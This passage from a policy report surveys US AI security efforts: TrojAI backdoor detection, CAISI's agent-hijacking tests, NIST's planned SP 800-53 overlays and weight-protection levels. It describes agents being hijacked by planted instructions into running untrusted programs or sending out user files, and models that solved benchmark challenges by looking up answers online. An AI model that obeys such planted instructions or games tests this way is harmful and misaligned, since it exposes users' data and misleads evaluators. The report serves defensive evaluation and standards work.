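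Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is an unsolved problem and that today's largest language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body, check where their models and data came from, and monitor models in use. TrojAI produced public sets of test models and a working procedure for sealed tests, but no test that could certify a large language model as free of backdoors.

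### DARPA's programmes

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) addressed a related problem for the military. DARPA's *GARD* explains that the programme responded to research on evasion attacks. It mostly dealt with attacks on models in use that had not been tampered with, whereas TrojAI was designed to detect whether someone had tampered with a model before delivery.

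GARD focused on tools that anyone could use, and DARPA (2021) describes two of them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside the programme, is a software library for attacking models and defending them against evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Armory, a testbed built on the Toolbox, lets researchers test a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. This addresses the field's common habit of publishing defences that work only against the attacks their inventors chose. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and had already given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

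Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build an exemplary red team with the tools and skills to attack whole military systems as an enemy would. DARPA says that researchers have confirmed many attacks in simulations and under controlled physical conditions, but that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, wants to know how an enemy could combine several kinds of attack to do real harm. BAE Systems received one of the contracts, worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

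SABER may find that some laboratory attacks hardly matter in the field, because dust, distance or a human operator defeats them. It may also find that these attacks do matter there. Either result would help NIST decide which attacks need a control, if the Pentagon can share it.

### CAISI's tests of agent hijacking

CAISI's best-documented security experiment concerns agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests on agents that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the best at resisting such attacks.

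CAISI's staff based their test on AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent with simulated tools receives a legitimate task and comes across planted instructions while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding more serious attacker tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's files to a stranger, and then published their additions.

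The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, for the same reason that TrojAI sealed its test models. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

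The model was the same in both tests, so the rise from 11% to 81% reflects the attackers' effort. A supplier could truthfully have reported the lower figure. Readers of an agent's security score therefore need to know who attacked the agent, for how long, and whether they wrote attacks for that model or reused old ones.

CAISI's staff next looked at five of the attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. Running a malicious program succeeded often and could make many other attacks possible. Stealing the files succeeded less often, though one success could do serious harm. An average that gives these tasks the same weight as the harmless email is a poor measure of risk.

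They also repeated each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when they counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. If every attack had only a 10% chance of working on each attempt, independent of the others, about 93% would work at least once in 25 attempts. The lower figure of 80% suggests that some attacks failed nearly every time.

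Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the percentages should not be applied to its successors. However, a larger, later exercise suggests that the problem has persisted. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once.

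Attacks worked far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on less robust ones too, while the reverse was less common. Testers can therefore get a reasonable first impression of a new model by trying attacks that have already worked on a robust one. The contest does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, since hundreds of people were trying to make them fail.

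### Access to models and classified testing

CAISI could buy access to a public model, but it depends on the developer for access before release or for deeper access than customers get. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Under these agreements, CAISI's staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that, combined with a hijacking attack, let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Developers have an obvious reason to want this kind of help, but less reason when a test might delay a release or embarrass them, and outsiders have little means of checking how such cases turn out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing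 Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its wider voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a lawsuit.

Some tests require classified information that NIST does not hold. To check whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know the correct answer, so the Energy Department does this work. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024, and the two organizations later built a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. The filter was right 96% of the time in early tests. The NSA's benchmark for cyber capabilities is also classified, so few of the people affected by either agency's results can examine how the testers reached them.

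In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and run joint tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. It is unclear whether the taskforce still meets.

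In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $20 million over five years to ACTION, an institute led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, that studies AI for cyber defence. The NSF also ran a separate $20 million programme with the private funder Open Philanthropy, which paid for research on the safety of systems that learn. Both efforts are relevant to the security of models, though it is not the main subject of either.

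CAISI is still active. In July 2026 it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which compares a Chinese model with others on tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. On 24 November it asked for public comments on NIST's draft about measuring how much AI systems help their users. Recent figures for CAISI's staff and budget are hard to find, but in fiscal 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, about two and a half times the value of BAE's single SABER contract.

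### NIST's evaluation platform of July 2026

Public tests become less reliable once their questions and answers are online, because a model may have learned them in training or an agent may look them up. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, NIST identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution on the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The staff found these cases by reading records of what the agents had done. Someone who looked only at the scores would have credited the models with skills they had not used.

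In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models with data available nowhere else, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). NIST keeps this data to itself, as it did in TrojAI. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026), but not resistance to attack. NIST could add security tests later, and it already knows from TrojAI how to run other people's software on sealed data.

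Sealed data has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes, and NIST has to keep writing new ones because every score it gives out reveals a little about the old ones. CAISI's results also show that in hijacking tests, a fixed set of attacks, secret or not, soon understates what a determined attacker can do, so a security platform would need people as well as data.

### Proposals for shared testbeds

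Two Senate bills would give the agencies a shared place to do this work. The TEST AI Act would set up a pilot testbed where the Energy Department and NIST develop and refine measurement standards for assessing AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*. A testbed here is a physical or virtual facility equipped for rigorous tests that others can repeat.

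The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced, would write CAISI into law. It would give NIST and the Energy Department a year to set up a joint testbed programme, in coordination with the NSF. The agencies could use the supercomputers at the Energy Department's laboratories and the NSF's pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. They would have to give priority to finding security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds if necessary. Developers could submit models for testing voluntarily. The programme would expire seven years after the bill became law.

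Agencies already cooperate without such a law, so the bill would mainly make that cooperation permanent and add some duties that individual projects tend to neglect. These include making tests automated and repeatable where practicable, and designing versions that need little computing as well as versions that need a lot. Limited computing is a problem for a company with one security engineer, and it was also a problem in TrojAI. NIST ran its tests on a machine with six graphics processors, and later four newer ones, and each detector took so long that researchers could run only the best ones on the extra language models.

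Two provisions could limit the programme. The Energy Department would normally have to charge NIST or the NSF for using its laboratories, though a waiver is possible, and the bill forbids the Commerce Department and the NSF to spend Energy's money. The part of the bill that creates the testbeds sets no budget for them, so NIST could have a legal right to facilities it cannot afford. The bill also restricts access to a developer's confidential material to the developer and NIST. Read literally, this would exclude the Energy Department's own scientists, even when they are running the test. Congress could fix this with a few words, and it would be sensible to do so before a developer raises the issue.

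### Can small teams keep pace?

Critics of this arrangement argue that a few small teams with little money cannot keep up with companies that release new models every few months. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators outside government, though questions persist about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

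CAISI's record answers part of the objection by showing that a small team can get a lot done when it chooses a narrow question and others have built most of the tools. CAISI published its hijacking tests about three months after the release of the model they examined. The work required a framework developed elsewhere, several days of programming and a joint exercise with British colleagues. For the larger contest, Gray Swan recruited the attackers and CAISI contributed to the analysis.

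The objection is stronger when it concerns what the studies cover. They deal with hijacking and with what attackers can do with models, but they are much less help to a buyer who wants to know whether a model contains a backdoor. CAISI can examine a developer's unreleased model or internal security only if the developer invites it. Three months is also a long time when people start using a product on the day it is released.

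More money would buy staff, computers and fresh test data, but TrojAI suggests that it would not necessarily speed up the research. The programme ran for several years and began with image classifiers, the obvious subject in 2019. It had no suitable language models with public weights until 2023. The final report by Reese and colleagues lists reasoning models, AI agents and most models above seven billion parameters among the things the programme had not covered.

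## Turning research into security controls

Security controls help an operator who has read about CAISI's hijacking tests decide what to change, and they help an auditor decide what to look for. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, holds about a thousand controls and additions to them, which NIST wrote mainly for ordinary software. Since August 2025 the agency has been adapting the catalogue to AI through documents called overlays. By early December 2026 it had published a concept paper and an outline, but no overlay, even as a draft for public comment.

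### How SP 800-53 is built

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers threats from hostile attacks and foreign intelligence services to human error and natural disasters. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, CM for configuration management, SR for supply chain risk management and SI for system and information integrity.

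A base control states a duty. Enhancements add to it and carry a number in brackets, so SI-7(1) is the first enhancement of SI-7. Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. RA-5, for example, requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities at a frequency it chooses. One agency might write "every week" and another "every quarter", and both would meet the control. Each control comes with a discussion, which explains the duty and gives examples but adds no duties.

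Agencies don't apply every control in the catalogue. An agency first rates a system low, moderate or high for the harm that would result from a loss of each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest of the three ratings sets the system's level. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists a starting set of controls for each level, called a baseline. The agency then tailors the baseline by filling in values the controls leave blank, adding controls and dropping those that don't apply. Federal agencies are required by law to follow this process, as a later section explains.

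NIST distinguishes a safeguard's strength from its assurance, meaning how confident anyone can be that it works. Encryption of stored weights is strong and offers good assurance. A filter that screens prompts may be fairly strong, but assurance is much harder to get because a tester can try only a tiny share of the prompts an attacker might write.

### What an overlay changes

An overlay is tailoring that one group does on behalf of many. The group adds, modifies or removes controls for a particular technology, industry or mission, and suggests values for the blanks. Any community of interest can write one, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*. NIST has published overlays for industrial control systems and for sensitive but unclassified government information. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), a guide for federal technologists,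 advises people who run systems in laboratories or factories that they probably need to apply overlays.

*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes a four-step method for building AI overlays. The steps are choosing a use of AI, assessing what could go wrong, selecting and tailoring controls for each risk, and comparing the result with the controls an organisation already has. The sample controls for a poisoned model include access limits, change approval, input checks, supply-chain controls and SI-7 (software, firmware and information integrity).

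The concept paper of 14 August 2025 proposed five uses. The January 2026 outline (NIST, 2026) includes an introduction and would cover the five uses in four overlays, one of which would address both kinds of agent system.

| Planned volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
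| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups |

The table follows the planned order of release. The first overlay will cover two business uses of predictive AI, forecasting equipment failure and screening job applicants, and will not deal with large language models. The third overlay will be for developers, who hold the weights of the largest models, and the last will be on agents.

The outline contains 11 worked controls and a list of 48 further candidates. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) requires an organisation to give each user only the access a task needs. NIST extends it to training pipelines, monitoring agents and the services that run a finished model. Organisations should consider giving each of these its own identity, instead of a shared password, and restricting it to specific datasets, model files and computers. An attacker who takes over the monitoring software could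 not then rewrite the training data.

NIST makes a larger change to SC-7(10). In ordinary systems, this control is meant to stop data from leaving a network without permission. NIST also applies it to what an attacker can learn from a model's replies, and suggests testing whether someone could feed records into the model that make it reveal others. The entry covers deployment and maintenance but not training, on the grounds that ordinary methods may prevent theft during training. That assumption may be reasonable for a model used for factory maintenance, but it would be a poor one for a company training a frontier model, since a partly trained copy is already worth stealing.

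Six of the 11 worked controls lie outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that adopted the overlay would have to do more than that baseline requires. But NIST does not change the wording of the requirement in any of the 11. It adds discussion to each, and for RA-5 it also suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets. If the final overlays follow this pattern, most of the AI-specific advice will be explanation, and an assessor will have little basis for failing an organisation that ignores it.

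Each entry also lists the attacks it addresses, using the identifiers from NIST's taxonomy. Some of these matches still look rough. For the denial-of-service control, the outline lists only the identifier for model extraction, an attack on confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues are revising the taxonomy and its index, so the team may have to redo the matches before the first overlay comes out.

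MeriTalk reported that NIST does not intend the overlays as complete security frameworks and assumes that safeguards such as access control and incident response are already in place. The outline goes further and assumes that an organisation has rated its AI system as moderate and implemented the whole moderate baseline. Federal agencies are used to this, but a start-up that has never worked from SP 800-53 would have to implement the baseline first. A moderate rating may also be too low for some frontier models. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption.

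### SI-7 for the files of a fine-tuned model

SI-7, "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity", is among the 48 candidates, but NIST has not yet published any tailoring for it. The original control requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information it specifies, and to take the actions it specifies when the tools find a change. SI-7(1) adds checks at startup, after certain events or at regular intervals. SI-7(5), also a candidate, requires an automatic response, such as shutting the system down.

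Suppose a federal benefits office downloads a language model with published weights, fine-tunes it on past correspondence and runs it on its own servers to draft letters. Besides the weights, the model has configuration files, standing instructions and a tokenizer, a file that sets how the software splits text into tokens. Fine-tuning often also produces an adapter, a small file that modifies what the original weights do. An attacker could change the letters by altering any of these parts, so checking only the weights would leave most of them unchecked. The table shows NIST's proposed template filled in for this hypothetical case.

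| Part of the template | Possible entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle phases | Training, deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | The office already checks the operating system and ordinary programs on its servers |
| First blank: what to check | Weights, adapter, tokenizer, configuration, standing instructions, filter settings and the program that loads them |
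| Second blank: what to do | Refuse to load the model, return to the last approved version, alert the security team and keep the altered file as evidence |
| Discussion | How to set new reference values after each approved round of fine-tuning |
| Related attack | NISTAML.026, model poisoning |

In practice the office would work through these steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, an engineer computes a hash of every downloaded file and compares it with a list that the model's developer has digitally signed.
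2. Fine-tuning changes or adds files, so the developer's list no longer covers everything. Once the new version has passed its tests, a second person approves it, and the office signs its own list of hashes. The list also records which base model, data and code went into the new version.
3. The office keeps the signing key away from the accounts that run the training. Otherwise an intruder who altered the weights could sign a new list to match.
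4. The program that serves the model checks the signature and the hashes each time it loads the files, and again at set intervals. This is cheap. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a server that can read and hash two gigabytes a second checks it in 70 seconds.
5. If a hash does not match, the program refuses to load the model and the office carries out the actions in the second blank.

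An assessor would use SP 800-53A, NIST's companion assessment guide, which provides three methods: examining records, interviewing staff and testing. For this control, the records would include the signed lists, their approvals and logs showing that the checks ran on schedule. In interviews, the assessor could ask who can use the signing key and what happened the last time a check failed.

The tests are the most informative part of the assessment. In a copy of the system, the assessor changes one byte of the weights and checks whether the model still loads and whether anyone receives an alert. The assessor could also replace the adapter or add an unlisted file to see whether the checks cover everything. A harder test is to restore an older approved version with a known weakness. Its signature is still valid, so a system that checks only signatures will accept it.

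The office could pass all of these tests with a backdoored model. If the supplier planted a backdoor, or a poisoned letter got into the fine-tuning data, the office would sign the hashes of a compromised model and protect it. TrojAI's testers did not find a reliable way to rule out backdoors in large language models. The office therefore also needs controls for tracking where models and data come from (SR-4) and for penetration testing (CA-8), both on NIST's list.

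Models that keep learning can also be manipulated through the results they learn from. Both uses in NIST's first overlay involve updating the model with results, such as which new employees did well. If software approves each update automatically, someone who can influence the results can alter the model without breaking any rule, and the change will count as authorised under SI-7. Each update therefore has to be checked by a person, or at least by a test that the attacker cannot influence, before it is signed.

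### Do controls for ordinary software suit AI?

Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". They point out that many organisations already know SP 800-53 and have procedures for assessing it. In the invitation to their presentation, NIST promised to address concerns specific to AI "without reinventing the wheel". This approach has merit because a model is a set of files on a server, and a thief who takes them will probably use a stolen password or an unpatched program. An agency that wrote a separate rulebook for AI would also need new assessors, new forms and years to find the rulebook's mistakes.

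Critics doubt that AI behaves enough like other software. In ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2025), Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni argues that when one AI directs another, AI itself sets the parameters, so operators cannot control the system deterministically in the way some of NIST's guidance suggests. Ruzzi was criticising NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, but the point applies to the overlays too.

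Several controls on NIST's list depend on software behaving predictably. SI-10 requires an organisation to check that input is valid. A program can easily check that a sensor reading lies between two limits, but no comparable rule separates valid from invalid requests in plain English. SI-10(3), titled "Predictable Behavior", concerns how a system responds to invalid input. SA-17(3) requires a developer to write a formal specification and show that the product matches it, but nobody has such a specification for what a network's weights should compute.

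The outline's entry on malicious commands, SI-3(8), has the same problem. NIST suggests examining incoming data for commands, much as programmers identify attacks on databases. This could work for a model that reads numbers from sensors, but it would not work for a language model because its instructions arrive mixed with its other text.

Other controls do not depend on what the model will do. AC-6 limits what it can reach, SC-39 isolates its processes from others, and AU-2 determines which events the system logs. The objection is therefore strong against controls that try to judge a model's input or output, but much weaker against those that restrict the environment it runs in. Ruzzi's chained systems make even these restrictions harder to write, because each AI may pass its permissions to the next, which is a good reason not to leave the volume on agents until last.

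Assessment also has to change, because assessors usually test a safeguard only once to see whether it works. CAISI's testers got quite different results when they repeated each attack 25 times, so a single attempt to hijack an agent provides almost no evidence. Even 100 failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. If 3% of attacks on an agent succeed and the attempts are independent, there is still about a 5% chance that all 100 will fail.

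SP 800-53 could accommodate this, since its blanks can hold a number of attempts and a maximum failure rate as well as a number of days. NIST takes a step in this direction under SA-15(1) in the outline, where it does not expect organisations to deploy a model that misses their own quality metrics. But it suggests no figures, so an organisation under pressure to launch could choose a lenient one. NIST has also invited reviewers to propose controls that the catalogue lacks. The list of candidates includes continuous monitoring (CA-7), an approach that NIST said in June had mathematical support.

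### How far the overlays have got

NIST usually develops guidance in public and in stages. The *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) shows the sequence for a related project. After initial research, staff publish a concept paper that sets out the scope and approach. They hold a workshop and working sessions with a "community of interest", a group that outsiders can join. They then produce a preliminary draft, hold another workshop, publish an initial public draft with a formal comment period, and issue the final text. If the comments reveal serious problems, NIST may add a second public draft.

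The overlay project has followed a looser version of this, with an open Slack channel where NIST invited anyone interested to discuss the text with its investigators. The project has missed two of its targets.

| Date | Step or target |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | NIST publishes the concept paper |
| Early fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025 | First target for a public draft |
| 8 January 2026 | NIST publishes the annotated outline, a discussion draft for a workshop six days later |
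| 13 February 2026 | Deadline for early comments on the outline |
| 30 June 2026 | Second target: public drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the end of the third fiscal quarter |
| 20 October 2026 | NIST renames the project from COSAiS to COSIS |
| 2027 | Target for the final texts of all volumes, "pending available resources" |

NIST announced the first target in its answers to common questions and the second in the outline. By 2 December 2026, nearly 16 months after the concept paper, NIST had still posted only that paper and the outline on its project page, and had not explained the delay there. To finish in 2027, it would have to complete five volumes in about a year, none of which was past the outline stage.

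NIST can work faster. It published a draft of SP 800-218A, its guidance on developing generative AI securely, at the end of April 2024 and the final version on 26 July, the deadline President Biden had set in an executive order. That document extended an existing framework and was much smaller than the overlay series, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, its speed suggests that the delay is due partly to staffing and priorities, not only to the time public consultation takes.

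The overlays are optional, so an agency can tailor SP 800-53 for a language model now, using the taxonomy as a reference, without waiting for them. But each agency would then set the unspecified details of the controls for itself, and a supplier with ten federal customers could face ten versions of SI-7. A common overlay is meant to prevent this.

### NIST's other documents on AI security

The overlays are one of several overlapping NIST projects, and readers often confuse them.

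| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Choosing and tailoring specific safeguards | Concept paper and outline only |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Setting priorities for AI and cybersecurity | Preliminary draft; comments closed 30 January 2026 |
| SP 800-218A | Developing generative AI models securely | Final since July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second public draft; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
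| AI 800-2 | Running automated tests of language models | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| CAISI's work on agents | Measuring and improving the security of agents | Request for information |

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, or **Cyber AI Profile**, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is structured around the framework's outcomes, which are the results an organisation should achieve. Its three themes are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. DHInsights describes it as the strategic counterpart to the overlays. A manager might use the Profile to decide whether to fund protection against model tampering this year, and an engineer would then use an overlay to find out which files to check.

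NIST discussed the comments with its community of interest in three online sessions in April and May. At the first, staff presented proposed changes for participants to test, according to a paper that NIST (2026) circulated beforehand. The last dealt with formats for different kinds of readers, as NIST (2026) announced. NIST reportedly planned to release the initial public draft in 2026. Late in the year, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

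SP 800-218A, which is for developers of AI models, adds practices for generative AI to NIST's general framework for secure software development and identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan to match both with SP 800-53 controls in the overlay for developers. A company that already follows SP 800-218A could then see which of those controls it meets.

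**AI 800-1** addresses a different danger, which is that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), it advises developers of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many uses, on managing this risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may leave the files untouched, so SI-7 would not detect the misuse. NIST still called AI 800-1 a draft in October 2026, 19 months after the comment period closed.

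**AI 800-2** concerns measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three parts: setting objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It could help an assessor judge whether a supplier's security scores are meaningful. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from a Princeton University website, researchers argue that accuracy is not enough and urge NIST to make reliability a main objective as well. Reliability also matters for security because attackers can keep trying.

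CAISI is at an earlier stage with agents. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes CAISI's request for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, from development to use. Such a request collects evidence for later guidance.

The numbering has become harder to follow. NIST numbered CAISI's November draft on measuring uplift SP 2400-801. It is a new document, not the next version of AI 800-1, and comments are due by 22 February 2027. Outside groups have tried to help readers keep track. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, matches 51 weaknesses of generative AI with controls in 25 frameworks from NIST and others. A small company can use it to avoid repeating work, but a match does not show that the control works.

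### From NIST texts to international standards

A voluntary consensus standard is one that companies, governments and other interested parties agree on through an open procedure. The best-known international ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations, and the American National Standards Institute, a private body, represents the United States. A joint ISO and IEC committee called SC 42 handles AI. NIST staff sit with companies on the committee that prepares the American position.

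A NIST text can enter this system when American delegates propose it as the basis of a new project or offer passages for a draft. Delegates from other countries then comment, revise and vote, with one vote per country. The process often takes two or three years. The published standard may include NIST's definitions but not its controls, or the reverse. US law encourages federal agencies to use consensus standards where they can, so agencies may later adopt NIST's ideas through an ISO standard.

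While drafting its documents, NIST prepares for standards bodies to use them. Vassilev and colleagues say the taxonomy of attacks is meant to inform other standards, and an employee of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the latest draft. The draft Cyber AI Profile includes a call for patent claims, in which NIST asks companies to disclose patents that users would need to license. ISO and IEC require similar disclosures. In 2025 NIST also began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and then hands to a standards body.

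There is some evidence that other countries use the results. A guide to testing AI from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2 for the particular difficulties of testing agents, though citing a draft falls far short of adopting it. NIST's influence inside ISO and IEC is harder to trace because their committees circulate most working drafts only to members.

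American policy may make international agreement harder. Pillitteri and Vassilev list "ensure dominance of U.S. AI standards" among CAISI's official tasks, and delegates from other countries have little reason to vote for that. The British government has been quicker to get its guidance adopted. It published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and by April the European standards body ETSI had issued a technical specification based on it. Suppliers can use that specification now, while NIST has yet to release the first public draft of its overlays.

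## Protecting model weights from theft

The overlay that NIST plans for AI developers will have to cover model weights, which are expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the files avoids that expense, and the owner cannot get the copy back. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and possibly a second.

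Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets, because a terabyte of numbers is too large to memorise and most staff can use a model without reading its files. An engineer can remember a network's design and take it to a new employer, and developers collect much of their training data from public sources.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, ranked by operational capacity (OC) from OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

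| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
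| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The security levels gave companies and officials a shared vocabulary, but are based mostly on expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence cannot settle this because the most capable attackers are the least likely to get caught. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 it considered SL5 "currently not possible".

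### A draft standard for the highest level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since written part of SL5 as an overlay on SP 800-53. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that draws on former officials and security staff from AI companies. The draft has no official status. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

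The design uses a network with no connection to the outside world. "Weight enclaves" inside it, each in a single building, hold the weights and the few programs that must read them. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments elsewhere on the network.

| Control | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights, and one of them must hold the highest of five vetting levels |
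| CM-7(5), authorised software | An enclave runs only tested and signed programs, and nobody writes code interactively inside it |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Two people with the highest vetting are always present, and everyone else has an escort |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave |
| SR-9, tamper protection | AI chips detect or resist physical attack |

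These entries are more specific than the ones in NIST's January outline, which mostly add discussion. They also apply SC-7(10) to training, which NIST's entry leaves out. An assessor could measure the maximum rate of an outgoing connection and compare it with the cap, although each organisation would still set the cap.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that developers now have to either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, and it proposes overlays on SP 800-53. The SL5 Task Force plans to work with NIST and AI companies on voluntary standards, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

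### Fewer people, fewer programs and safer chips

The simplest safeguard is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface is a compromise that lets researchers prompt the model or request a fine-tuning run through a program that has no command for copying the files. That program then becomes a target for attackers, so it should be small and contain little outside code.

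Anthropic (2026) published an October 2024 plan to apply the same idea to its own staff. Employees would have no standing access to weights. To get temporary access, they would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The company also planned to put fake weights on its systems, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

Two-person approval fails if both people are working for the thief, so companies also have to vet and monitor staff. A private employer cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can for a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest approximation of a government clearance that a private company can feasibly achieve, and leave open whether it is enough to protect against a state.

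Confidential computing protects weights from the machines they run on. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but the computer has to decrypt it before use, and an administrator or intruder who controls the machine can then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the steps are different:

1. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of the processor.
2. The processor sends a signed record of its identity and the software it has loaded. This is called remote attestation.
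3. A separate key server compares the record with an approved list and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the rest of the machine cannot read them.

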